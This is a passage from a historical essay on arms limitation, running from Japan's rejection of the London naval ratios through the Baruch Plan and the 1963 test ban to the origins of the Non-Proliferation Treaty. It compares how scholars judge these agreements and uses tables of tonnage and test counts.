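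Article 18 of the treaty set the delay. The United States planned to have 15 heavy cruisers, totaling 150,000 tons, by 1935. It could not complete the sixteenth before 1936, the seventeenth before 1937 or the eighteenth before 1938. If it built as fast as these dates allowed and Japan stayed at 108,400 tons, Japan's share would change as follows.

| Year | American heavy cruisers | Japan's share by tonnage |
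|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 15 | 72.3% |
| 1936 | 16 | 67.8% |
| 1937 | 17 | 63.8% |
| 1938 | 18 | 60.2% |

The treaty expired on 31 December 1936. Japan had conceded the 60% ratio the United States wanted, but that ratio could not be reached until 1938, a year after the treaty had ended. The powers had also agreed to meet in 1935 to negotiate the next treaty, when Japan would still have more than 70%. This postponed the dispute over 70% to a conference at which Japan would have strong reason to refuse to accept the last three American ships.

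### The revolt in Tokyo

Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the terms on 1 April. The chief of the naval general staff was now Kato Kanji, the admiral who had wept over the 60% ratio in 1921. He had seemed to accept the compromise but then tried to appeal to the Emperor to block it, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. The navy argued that, under the constitution, the Emperor commanded the armed forces through the naval staff, so a cabinet that fixed the size of the fleet against the staff's advice was usurping his authority. The cabinet replied that a treaty involved foreign policy and money as well as strategy.

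Kato resigned on 10 June, and the Emperor ratified the treaty on 2 October. To secure ratification, the government had to assure the treaty's opponents that it would improve existing ships, train crews harder, rely more on aircraft, and build up the fleet once the treaty lapsed. Much of this plan compensated for the limits on ships with training and land-based aircraft, which the treaty did not restrict.

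Admirals elsewhere disliked the treaty too. In July 1930 the *New York Times* printed a table comparing the treaty's British and American critics, and each group believed that the treaty condemned its own navy to permanent inferiority. But the Senate approved it by 58 votes to 9, and the House of Commons passed it without a vote. In Japan the treaty's opponents took control of the navy. During 1933 the navy forced senior officers who had supported the treaty into early retirement, and new regulations gave the naval staff control over the size of the fleet, so that no later cabinet could overrule it on this, as Hamaguchi's had.

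Hall partly blames the treaties for this, because they gave Japanese nationalists a grievance and isolated the politicians who had signed them. The ratio also gave the navy a specific cause to organise around. But it is hard to say how much the ratio contributed, because the Depression and then the army's campaign in Manchuria from 1931 also weakened those politicians.

### Japan's withdrawal

Japan's demands grew quickly. In 1932 it proposed a limit of 73% of American strength in battleships (a ratio of 11:8), 83% in heavy cruisers, and equality in everything else. By the end of 1933 it wanted equality in every category. One senior admiral told the American naval attaché that Japan would demand parity at the next conference and would "return home" if the demand was rejected.

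American shipbuilding partly explains the timing. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt used public-works money to order 32 warships, and in March 1934 the Vinson-Trammell Act authorised 102 more, enough to fill the American quotas by 1942. Japan had almost no quota left, so it could build little in response. In the classes limited by the London treaty, its tonnage was close to 100% of America's, but the new American ships would reduce that ratio towards the treaty's 70%. Japanese nationalists also noticed that the American navy secretary wanted a fleet able to protect every overseas possession, and a fleet that could defend the Philippines could also attack Japan.

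The London limits also left room for substitution. The treaty separated heavy from light cruisers by their guns, but both could displace 10,000 tons. Japan had designed cruisers with 6-inch guns at 8,500 tons, so the United States ordered four new ones of 10,000 tons. Britain asked for smaller ships, and when the Americans refused, it raised its own new cruisers to 8,900 tons.

On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that would end the Washington treaty for everyone. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that his government wanted to abolish the ratio system and to abolish or sharply limit "aggressive war vessels". It proposed the same upper limit for each country's navy. Papers Past's *Japan to Act* reported Saito as saying that Japan would discard half its navy in return for an equal limit.

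The offer favored Japan. If Japan had halved its nine battleships and the others had come down to the same number, the United States and Britain would each have scrapped ten or eleven of their fifteen. Both also had more than one ocean to guard, so equal fleets would have left Japan by far the strongest power in the western Pacific. Roosevelt was considering a 20% cut for everyone, which would have saved money but left the ratios unchanged.

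Britain meanwhile made its own ratio treaty with Germany. The Treaty of Versailles had restricted Germany to a small navy without submarines, but in June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could build up to 35% of British naval strength. Measured against Britain's 1922 ceiling, this allowed 183,750 tons of capital ships, slightly more than France's 175,000. Germany was already building submarines and had laid down the battleship *Gneisenau* before the agreement was signed, as Naval Gazing (2019) notes. The agreement replaced limits that Britain was not going to enforce, and Germany was years from reaching the new ceiling.

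Hall counts the agreement as a failure because it did not slow German building, but he adds that it may have helped Britain by accident. The Admiralty knew what size of German fleet to expect and was not afraid of it, so the government may have spent money on aircraft that would otherwise have gone into battleships. This is a plausible guess about a decision nobody had to make.

The second London conference opened in December 1935. Japan again asked for a common upper limit, failed to get it, and walked out on 15 January 1936. In March, Britain, the United States and France signed a treaty that had no ratios or total tonnages. According to Military Wiki, it limited the size of individual ships, for instance to 23,000 tons for a carrier and 8,000 for a light cruiser, and let a party depart from the limits if another country exceeded them. The parties also agreed to exchange information about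 new ships. Hall calls these terms "rules of gentlemanly conduct for the naval race that followed".

The Washington treaty and the London quotas both ended on 31 December 1936. Japan had prepared for this by timing many ships in its 1934 programme for completion in 1937. In 1934, the year it gave notice, it had also begun designing the *Yamato*, a battleship about twice the size that the Washington treaty allowed. It laid the keel in 1937, when this was no longer a violation. The notice period was meant to warn the other parties, but it also gave Japan two years to prepare lawfully.

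### Fleets and quotas

Roosevelt's programme came late. Hoover asked Congress for no new ships during his presidency, according to Hoffman, and from 1923 to 1932 Congress authorised only one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines. The table compares the two fleets with the treaty ratios.

| Date and class | United States | Japan | Actual ratio | Treaty ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1927, modern cruisers built or building | 155,000 tons | 214,000 tons | 138% | none |
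| End of 1933, cruisers, destroyers and submarines | 368,920 tons | 366,450 tons | 99% | 70% |
| 1936, carriers | under 85,000 tons | 79,000 tons | over 92% | 60% |
| 1936, battleships | 15 ships | 9 ships | 60% | 60% |

The 1933 figures are each navy's London quota minus its shortfall. Hall gives the shortfalls as 157,280 tons for the United States and 600 tons for Japan, and the calculation assumes that they cover the four classes limited in 1930. The results are consistent with Hall's judgement that Japan had reached "effective parity" by 1934 simply by building up to the limits.

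The actual ratio matched the treaty only in battleships. In 1922 the powers set the battleship ceilings below their existing fleets and banned new ships, so the United States could meet its quota without spending anything on construction. In the other classes the quotas only permitted construction, and Japan used nearly all of its quota while the United States left much of its own unused.

Japan also cheated on the size of its ships. Its *Nachi* and *Atago* classes of heavy cruiser, which it declared at 10,000 tons, were reportedly about 3,000 tons heavier. If all 12 of Japan's heavy cruisers had been that much over, the hidden tonnage would have been 36,000 tons, less than a quarter of the American shortfall at the end of 1933. Hoffman adds that the extra tonnage did not give Japan any more ships, and finds no sign that it decided a battle in the Second World War. He thinks the United States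 bent the rules too, since the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were 3,000 tons over the limit. The cheating mattered more as a sign of what the Japanese navy thought of the treaty than for the tonnage it added.

### Which navy did the ratio hold back?

Hoffman argues that the treaties restrained Japan. It completed no new battleship for 15 years, and its building of smaller warships fell to a post-war low in 1930-31, when a government that favoured the London treaty was in power. He argues that the United States gave up nothing it would have built, because Congress had slowed the 1916 programme and cut the navy's funds before there was any treaty. In his memoirs, Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930, likewise blamed "Congress and the President, supported by the public" for the ships that were not built. Michael Krepon quotes him in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties*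 (2012) and notes that even in 1936 American plans did not aim to reach treaty strength until 1942.

Robert Kaufman's 1990 book on the naval treaties argued that American restraint tempted Japan into an unlimited naval race that ended with the attack on Pearl Harbor. His encyclopedia entry, *Washington Naval Arms Limitation Treaty*, compares this view with that of Emily Goldman (1994), who judges the treaties more favorably, chiefly because she thinks they were essential in preventing enmity between Britain and the United States. Both agree that naval limits made sense in the 1920s, when Britain, the United States and Japan were on good terms, but had become unrealistic by the 1930s.

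Hall thinks the treaties let Britain hand over naval supremacy gracefully to the United States, which it could not outbuild, but he calls the 5:3 ratio "a disastrous mistake" in the Pacific. It offended Japan without giving the western navies enough margin to fight in Japanese waters, especially once they had agreed not to fortify their bases in the region. Balfour had admitted in Washington that the ratio was not based on any exact calculation of what each navy needed. By Hall's account, Japan was secure enough behind its treaty fleet to expand in China from 1931 without challenge.

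Much of this argument depends on whether Congress would have paid for more ships without the treaties. On smaller warships the evidence favours Hoffman and Stimson, because a limit does not directly stop a country from building when its fleet is far below that limit. When Roosevelt and Congress did decide to build, the treaties allowed them to order more than a hundred ships. The quota may even have helped by giving them a respectable target.

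Hall describes how a limit can still discourage building indirectly. Governments that expected the next conference to lower the limits saw little point in building up to the current ones. Britain cut its cruiser programmes in 1927 and 1929, hoping others would follow, and its Treasury used each coming conference as an argument against spending. Hall says American governments were open to the same hope, but his examples are British. Kaufman's case is therefore stronger against the habit of holding conferences than against the ratios themselves.

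The timing is also a difficulty for Kaufman's account. Japan outbuilt the United States in cruisers while the Americans held back, and it invaded Manchuria when American building was close to its lowest, but it stayed in the treaties throughout those years. In 1933 and 1934, when the United States started to fill its quota, Japan demanded parity and gave notice that it would leave. The ratio had done Japan little harm while the Americans left their share unused, but it threatened to do much more once they started using it. The Japanese navy had wanted to be rid of the ratio since 1921, so American building probably affected when Japan left more than whether it did.

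The treaties reduced the capacity to build warships as well as the fleets themselves, most of all in Britain. By the end of the 1920s, orders for guns and armour plate had fallen so far that the combine Vickers-Armstrong was the only supplier, much as Admiral Beatty had feared. American yards suffered less, because they had fewer specialised naval facilities to lose and because the United States began rearming in 1933, two years before Britain.

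The shift from battleships to carriers was an unplanned benefit, since carriers turned out to be far more useful in the Pacific war. All three navies would have preferred more battleships, and in the 1920s the American navy put battleship modernisation ahead of new carriers in its budget requests.

Japan was free to build after 1936 but did not gain lasting parity with the United States. When the treaties ended, Japan led in cruisers and was about level in carriers, but by 1939 the United States had more warships under construction than Japan. Kato Tomosaburo's warning about American industry had proved correct.

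## From the American nuclear monopoly to the 1963 test ban

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its officials did not expect the monopoly to last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the wartime bomb research, had predicted an American and British lead of three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They thought only international agreements could protect the country from the bigger bombs an arms race would bring.

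### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, presented the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The plan would create an International Atomic Development Authority to own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, beginning with the supply of uranium, and to license and inspect all other atomic activities. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. This would make verification easier, because any dangerous plant outside the Authority's control would be a violation and inspectors would not have to judge whether its purpose was peaceful.

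The speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), set out an order of steps:

1. Countries would adopt a charter, and the Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them.
2. The control system would start working, with penalties for violators that none of the five great powers could veto.
3. Only then would the manufacture of bombs stop, the United States dispose of the bombs it had, and the Authority receive full information on how to produce atomic energy.

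Baruch argued that a country needs "more than words to reassure it" before it gives up a winning weapon. He thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but only 12 months if it seized one of the Authority's plants.

The Soviet Union had no bombs but was working on one, so for it the plan amounted to a freeze at zero. The United States would keep its bombs until it was satisfied with the controls. If the plan broke down halfway, the Americans would still have their weapons and knowledge, while the Soviet Union would have opened its mines to foreigners and lost years of work. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned the plan in October 1946 as a device for keeping the American monopoly.

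The Soviet Union wanted to ban atomic weapons before setting up international control. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes how its early proposals left out control altogether, until a scientific adviser warned that this made the Soviet position look weak. In November 1946 Stalin agreed to add control and inspection, but within the Security Council, where he had a veto. Banning the weapons first was as risky for the United States as Baruch's sequence was for the Soviet Union. The Americans would have given up their bombs before anyone had a proven way to find a secret programme, and Stalin had begun a secret crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke.

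The commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the proposals went no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

The American report on which Baruch based his plan had relied on cooperation rather than immediate punishment (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). A gentler plan like that might have been harder to refuse, but it probably would not have changed the outcome. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet Union, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test.

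### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

By the end of 1958 the United States had carried out 194 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 83, according to the yearly counts in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. Despite having tested less, the Soviet Union had been calling for a test ban since the mid-1950s. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that American diplomats suspected it saw a ban as an easy way to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and as an excuse for refusing to give one to China. Calling for a ban also helped the Soviet Union in world opinion, because fallout had become a public fear. That fear dated from 1954, when an American test in the Pacific exploded with a force of 15 megatons (millions of tons of TNT) instead of the expected 8 and contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

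American officials disagreed about how a test ban would affect their lead. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs, and the Pentagon said the United States had to keep testing to stay ahead. A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe concluded the opposite in March 1958. It expected the United States to be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of the year, and reasoned that a halt would preserve that lead. Bethe later added that American laboratories could better continue developing weapons during a moratorium because they understood more about what happened inside an explosion.

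President Dwight Eisenhower was more concerned about the country's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in 1954. After the Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests in March 1958, he agreed to a conference of scientists in Geneva on how to detect tests. When the scientists reported that detection was feasible, he offered a one-year moratorium, and talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October.

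The moratorium was never a treaty, and Eisenhower let it lapse at the end of 1959. He declared the United States free to test but promised to announce any resumption in advance. None of the three powers tested until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union exploded a bomb during the Berlin crisis after giving a day's notice. It carried out 58 atmospheric tests by the end of the year, including one of about 50 megatons.

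The United States responded within two weeks, but only with small underground tests. Its atmospheric tests began on 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet ones. President John F. Kennedy's hesitation caused some of the delay, but his government also needed time to prepare. The Soviet Union, like Japan before 1937, had been able to prepare while the limit still held.

During the moratorium, the Soviet Union's total number of nuclear tests stayed at 43% of the American total. By the end of 1962 it had reached 74%, with 221 Soviet tests to 300 American ones. A count of tests is a crude measure of knowledge, but a Soviet diplomat used it in September 1961, when he told an American official that his country had resumed testing partly because the United States had tested so much more. The Soviet Union was in a better position to accept a ban in 1963 than in 1958.

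### Twenty inspections or three

Scientists using distant seismometers often could not tell underground explosions from small earthquakes. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit a sample of the suspicious sites in the Soviet Union, and the number of visits it asked for depended on how many ambiguous tremors it expected there each year.

The Geneva scientists thought that about 170 land-based monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to 5 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). Within months, the United States presented new data from its own underground tests that roughly doubled the estimate of the smallest explosion the system could identify. It also raised its estimate of the number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions. The Soviet delegates called this a diversion, and they were right to challenge the earthquake figures. Burr and Montford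 write that Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and that secrecy kept other scientists from finding the mistake for several years.

Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, raised a second difficulty that was harder to dismiss. He calculated that a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a huge underground cavity. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that this might reduce the seismic signal by a factor of 200, so a 100-kiloton explosion would look like one of half a kiloton. According to the mistaken earthquake figures, the Soviet Union had about 1,715 tremors of at least that size a year. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests". But the cavity would have been difficult to build. Even a 10-kiloton test needed one of about a million cubic metres, equal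 to a sphere 124 metres across.

In early 1960 the United States proposed to ban only underground tests that registered above magnitude 4.75, equivalent to about 20 kilotons. Inspectors would visit 20% of the unidentified tremors above that level, or about 20 a year. The United States and the Soviet Union then bargained over the number of inspections for three years.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
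|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 20 a year | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | 0 |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | none, under a limited ban | 0 |

A simple calculation shows why the number of inspections seemed to matter. Suppose there are 100 ambiguous tremors a year, inspectors choose among them at random, and they always recognise a test when they visit one. With 20 inspections, a country that carries out five secret tests has about a 67% chance of being caught. With 7 inspections the chance is 30%, and with 3 it is 14%. Intelligence could improve these odds by pointing inspectors to the most likely sites. But Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought a visit had only a very small chance of finding anything.

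The Americans demanded fewer inspections partly because the science improved. In 1962 the Vela research programme found that fewer tremors could be mistaken for nuclear tests than the Americans had feared. If there were only 35, seven inspections would again cover a fifth of them. Eisenhower and his advisers had also accepted by 1959 that a treaty needed only enough inspection to deter cheating.

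A compromise at five inspections a year looked natural to some participants. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* suggests that neither Kennedy nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, felt politically secure enough to propose it. Documents released later show that Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to settle at five, but the Soviet side would not go above three. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had already offered to accept two to four, which the negotiator denied. Khrushchev also said that agreeing to three had used up his credit with his colleagues.

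Even agreement on five inspections might not have produced a treaty. The parties had not agreed how inspectors would work, and the Americans wanted eight to ten automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union offered three. Khrushchev insisted that inspectors would be spies. He had some grounds, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the country. In his memoirs, Khrushchev gave a more revealing reason, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman attribute a similar motive to Iraq.

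### A ban without inspectors

Tests above ground were much easier to detect from abroad. They gave off radioactive debris, sound waves and electromagnetic signals, and American acoustic sensors picked up the Soviet test of 1 September 1961 almost at once. Underwater tests were also hard to hide, and secret tests in space would have been difficult and expensive. The case for inspectors therefore rested almost entirely on underground tests. If a treaty left those out, each side could use its own instruments to check compliance.

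Both sides had already proposed versions of this solution. Eisenhower offered an atmospheric ban in April 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered one in 1961 and 1962. The Soviet Union refused each time, objecting in 1962 that such a ban would let testing continue. It proposed its own three-environment ban in November 1961, but paired it with an unverified moratorium on underground tests, which the West rejected.

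On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a nuclear test ban limited to the atmosphere, space and the sea. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened the American and Soviet governments, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China was growing worse. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) also thought he wanted calmer relations in Europe so that he could cut defence spending. When the American envoy Averell Harriman and his British colleague Lord Hailsham met Khrushchev in Moscow on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. They replied that they would accept a ban in the three environments "without inspection", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The negotiators finished the text in ten days, and the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

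The treaty permits underground tests as long as the radioactive debris stays within the testing country's borders. It has no expiry date, but a party may leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject endanger its supreme interests. The Americans, with China in mind, had wanted this clause to mention nuclear explosions. Gromyko, by now foreign minister, refused, and the vaguer wording let both sides avoid naming any country.

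### Which side gained?

A week after the signing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, judged that the Soviet Union knew more than the United States about very large nuclear explosions, about as much about mid-sized ones and somewhat less about small ones (Office of the Historian, *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*). Test yields support the first judgement, since Soviet atmospheric tests averaged 1.13 megatons and American ones 0.66, calculated from the totals in Atomic Archive's *Total Nuclear Testing Yields*.

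The Chiefs then concluded that if both sides obeyed the treaty, the United States could not overtake the Soviet lead in large weapons, because that required atmospheric tests. They thought the Soviet Union could probably close the American lead in small weapons by testing underground.

They still supported the treaty. They had never thought the largest bombs important, and they judged the United States clearly ahead in its overall ability to fight a strategic nuclear war. Catching up in small weapons would also be expensive for a Soviet economy already under strain. Above all, they hoped the treaty would widen the split between the Soviet Union and China, and they thought this would make up for any foreseeable loss in technology.

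Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, was more confident. He had advised Kennedy in 1962 that even a ban on all tests would probably favour the United States, because it was ahead in making small, light weapons with high yields. He had also said that a ban limited to the atmosphere would let the country go on testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. After the signing he told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that the treaty would leave the United States with technology "which the Soviets will never be able to obtain". McNamara was trying to win over an annoyed ally, so he may have overstated his view. But the United States did have far more experience of underground testing, with 89 tests by the end of 1962 against the Soviet Union's two.

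The Chiefs attached four safeguards to their support:

- an aggressive, continuing programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories able to attract and keep good scientists
- facilities ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better means of detecting foreign tests and other violations

The third addressed the risk that the Soviets would suddenly withdraw and then carry out a long series of tests, much as they had in 1961. The United States kept ships, aircraft and staff ready for atmospheric testing until 1993, which cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion in all. Once the Chiefs had given their support, the Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19.

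In April the same Chiefs had opposed a ban on all tests because they feared that the Soviet Union could make important advances through underground explosions too weak to detect, while the United States obeyed the ban. Leaving underground tests legal removed this objection, but also the main restraint on the arms race.

### Testing moves underground

The table uses the counts in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945 to September 1996*. It leaves out the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and counts underwater tests as atmospheric.

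| | Atmospheric, to end of 1963 | Underground, to end of 1963 | Atmospheric, 1964-96 | Underground, 1964-96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union / Russia | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 5 | 46 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 23 | 22 |

Testing became more frequent as well. The United States averaged about 24 tests a year from 1951 to 1958 and 45 a year from 1964 to 1970. The Soviet average rose from 10 to 16. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which weakened public pressure for a complete ban. The powers made no serious effort to negotiate one for 14 years.

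In those first seven years the United States carried out almost three times as many tests as the Soviet Union. Underground testing cost more than atmospheric testing, which favoured the United States as the richer country. Its earlier experience also helped. But the Soviet Union tested more often than the United States in every year from 1976 to 1984. More tests do not prove better weapons, but the figures are more consistent with the Chiefs' forecast that the Soviet Union could catch up underground than with McNamara's "never".

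### China, West Germany and France

Both superpowers also wanted to limit countries that had no part in the negotiations. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he worried most about China. The Soviet Union worried most about West Germany, and about an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force at sea. The treaty's rules were the same for everyone, but they were harder on newcomers. A new nuclear power that joined would have to develop its bomb through costlier underground tests, while the existing powers could build on what they had learned from open-air tests.

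Harriman suggested early in 1963 that cooperation with Moscow might "compel China to stop nuclear development". On Kennedy's instructions, he sounded out Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev did not take this up. He argued that China would show more restraint once it had the bomb, and he was more interested in isolating China politically. Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would make it possible to call China to account when it tested.

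West Germany joined the treaty, though Adenauer complained bitterly that Washington had not consulted him. He objected mainly that East Germany's signature might imply Western recognition of its government, and said little about nuclear weapons.

France and China refused to sign, and both called the treaty superpower hypocrisy. France had carried out only four atmospheric tests and China had not tested at all, so signing would have meant giving up a method that the United States and the Soviet Union had each used more than 200 times. Kennedy tried to win over President Charles de Gaulle by offering to explore alternatives that might make French atmospheric tests unnecessary. De Gaulle answered that France could not accept help with conditions on how it used its weapons, because this would be "incompatible with sovereignty".

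In February 1963, the American arms control agency predicted that a test ban could press France and China into an early halt. McNamara doubted that China would sign, and the CIA had already concluded that Moscow was unlikely to gain enough influence to stop the Chinese programme. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964, 14 months after the test ban was signed in Moscow. France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

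## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its two classes of state

After China's first nuclear explosion in October 1964, American and Soviet officials feared that many other countries would follow. They responded with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which divides states into two classes. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in March 1970.

### The terms

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. A country that tested later, as India did in 1974, can join only as a non-nuclear state. Each of the five can veto any change to the date, because an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state.

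The table summarises the main duties in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | May not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a non-nuclear state to make them | May not make or receive nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
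| III | No duty to accept inspection | Must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| IV | Right to civil nuclear energy, and a duty to share technology | The same |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | The same |
| X | May leave on three months' notice | The same |

The treaty relies on safeguards for verification. Each non-nuclear state makes an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nobody diverts civil uranium or plutonium to weapons. All parties must also refuse to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards cover the material. Because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, inspectors can look for cheating without visiting missile bases. The inspected state therefore reveals less about its military weaknesses than in Coe and Vaynman's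 Iraqi case, which makes inspection easier to accept.

The inspection system works best when a state declares everything it has. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while party to the treaty. After inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up an additional protocol that gives them wider access to undeclared sites, but states can choose whether to accept it.

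The treaty sets no penalties. Serious cases can go to the Security Council, but the five nuclear-weapon states are its permanent members, and any of them can veto punishment. Baruch had insisted in 1946 that violators should have no veto to protect them.

### A shared interest between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union both expected to lose influence if more countries had the bomb. The CIA had considered China "near the margin of bare subsistence", so China's nuclear test suggested that many other countries could build a bomb too (Cameron, 2020, *What History Can Teach*). A committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, warned President Lyndon Johnson's government that American influence in Asia and the Middle East would shrink as regional powers acquired nuclear weapons, and that West Germany and other European countries would probably follow.

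American officials also worried about being drawn into other countries' nuclear crises. Intervening against a Soviet ally could lead to a war between the superpowers, but staying out would make American promises to defend other countries look empty.

Cameron quotes the scholar Hedley Bull, who observed at the time that such agreements served a joint interest in "the existing distribution of power". The two strongest powers were locking in their lead over everyone else, and the treaty did not regulate the balance between them. Neither had to scrap a warhead or slow its own building, so the treaty required much less of them than the Washington treaty had required of the United States, which gave up 15 unfinished capital ships.

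### Coe and Vaynman's collusion theory

Scholars have usually explained the NPT either as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else or as a grand bargain in which most states gave up the bomb in return for civil nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines the two accounts. It argues that the superpowers had to coerce some states, but could do so only because most others complied willingly.

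Suppose ten states can build a bomb. Eight would rather that nobody did, but each would build one if a rival did. The other two want one whatever happens. If nobody stops those two, they arm, their rivals respond, and the total may climb towards ten. If the superpowers can be relied on to stop the two, the other eight can safely hold back, so the superpowers have to coerce two states instead of ten.

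Both superpowers have to take part in the arrangement. If only the United States stopped its allies from acquiring nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union could gain by arming its own allies, and a state under American pressure could seek Soviet protection or technology. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the two governments reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and put the burden on other states.

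Coe and Vaynman also have to explain why the treaty came so late. They say the superpowers could have pushed for it in the 1950s, but each still saw advantages in letting selected allies have nuclear weapons. The superpowers changed their minds after France and China got the bomb and became much harder to manage. France challenged American leadership of NATO, and China quarrelled openly with the Soviet Union.

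As evidence, Coe and Vaynman document how the superpowers worked together in the negotiations and pressed other states to accept the treaty. Afterwards the two governments responded together to suspicious nuclear activity and refrained from helping or reassuring states that wanted the bomb. Coe and Vaynman also collected data on how the superpowers reacted when a state failed to join or comply, which supported the model's predictions.

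The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes this explanation in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), arguing that Soviet leaders worried much more about West Germany than about China. He thinks the superpowers turned to non-proliferation because each could now destroy the other and needed to stabilise Europe. One Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said that the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension.

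Soviet behaviour in 1974 fits that remark. West Germany had signed the NPT by then, and Moscow did not criticise India's first nuclear test. The United States made exceptions too. It needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Harold Brown, by then defence secretary, said of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". The United States also failed to stop Israel and South Africa from developing nuclear weapons, and asked both countries and Pakistan not to test or announce what they had.

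Nuti's objection weakens the theory's historical account more than its proposed mechanism. Two governments can collude for different reasons, and Soviet fear of West Germany would be reason enough. The exceptions are a bigger problem. The theory says that states willing to forgo nuclear weapons do so because the superpowers will stop the others. But the superpowers tolerated several determined states when they had more urgent priorities, and most other countries still did not acquire nuclear weapons.

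### Why most states accepted zero

For most non-nuclear states, the main rival was a neighbour that also had no nuclear weapons. The NPT holds both neighbours to the same limit of zero, and inspectors check that they comply. Cameron cites Matthew Harries's finding that enough non-nuclear states valued this mutual security too highly to risk it by holding out for disarmament.

Some states could also use their latent nuclear capacity to bargain for protection. According to Volpe (2018), American intelligence observed in 1975 that several allies had tried this. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea had at various times asked for more military help and firmer defence commitments, while Japan had bargained for the return of Okinawa. The tactic could work only for countries with enough nuclear skill to make the threat of building a bomb believable.

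The United States used threats as well as promises to keep its allies from acquiring nuclear weapons. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) describes seven decades in which it persuaded and coerced both friends and enemies to forgo them. For an enemy, the alternative to a deal could be war. In a model by Bas and Coe, a state with imperfect information about a rival's weapons programme waits until the programme seems close to success and then attacks, sometimes by mistake.

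Civil nuclear assistance was a weaker reason to join the treaty than the grand-bargain account suggests. The treaty let members keep cooperating with non-members, and the United States was wary of giving members extra help and of cutting off important holdouts such as Brazil.

The promise of disarmament was weaker still as a legal commitment. Article VI requires parties to "pursue negotiations" but sets no deadline or target number of warheads. Harries thinks the language helped governments accept second-class status, because they could present the treaty at home as a step towards peace. The language also gave them a standing right to complain.

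### West Germany's price

West Germany had the skill and money to build a nuclear bomb, and it faced a much larger Soviet army. Historians still dispute whether it wanted the bomb. Adenauer would not give up the option without something in return, because he feared that the superpowers would next make the country neutral.

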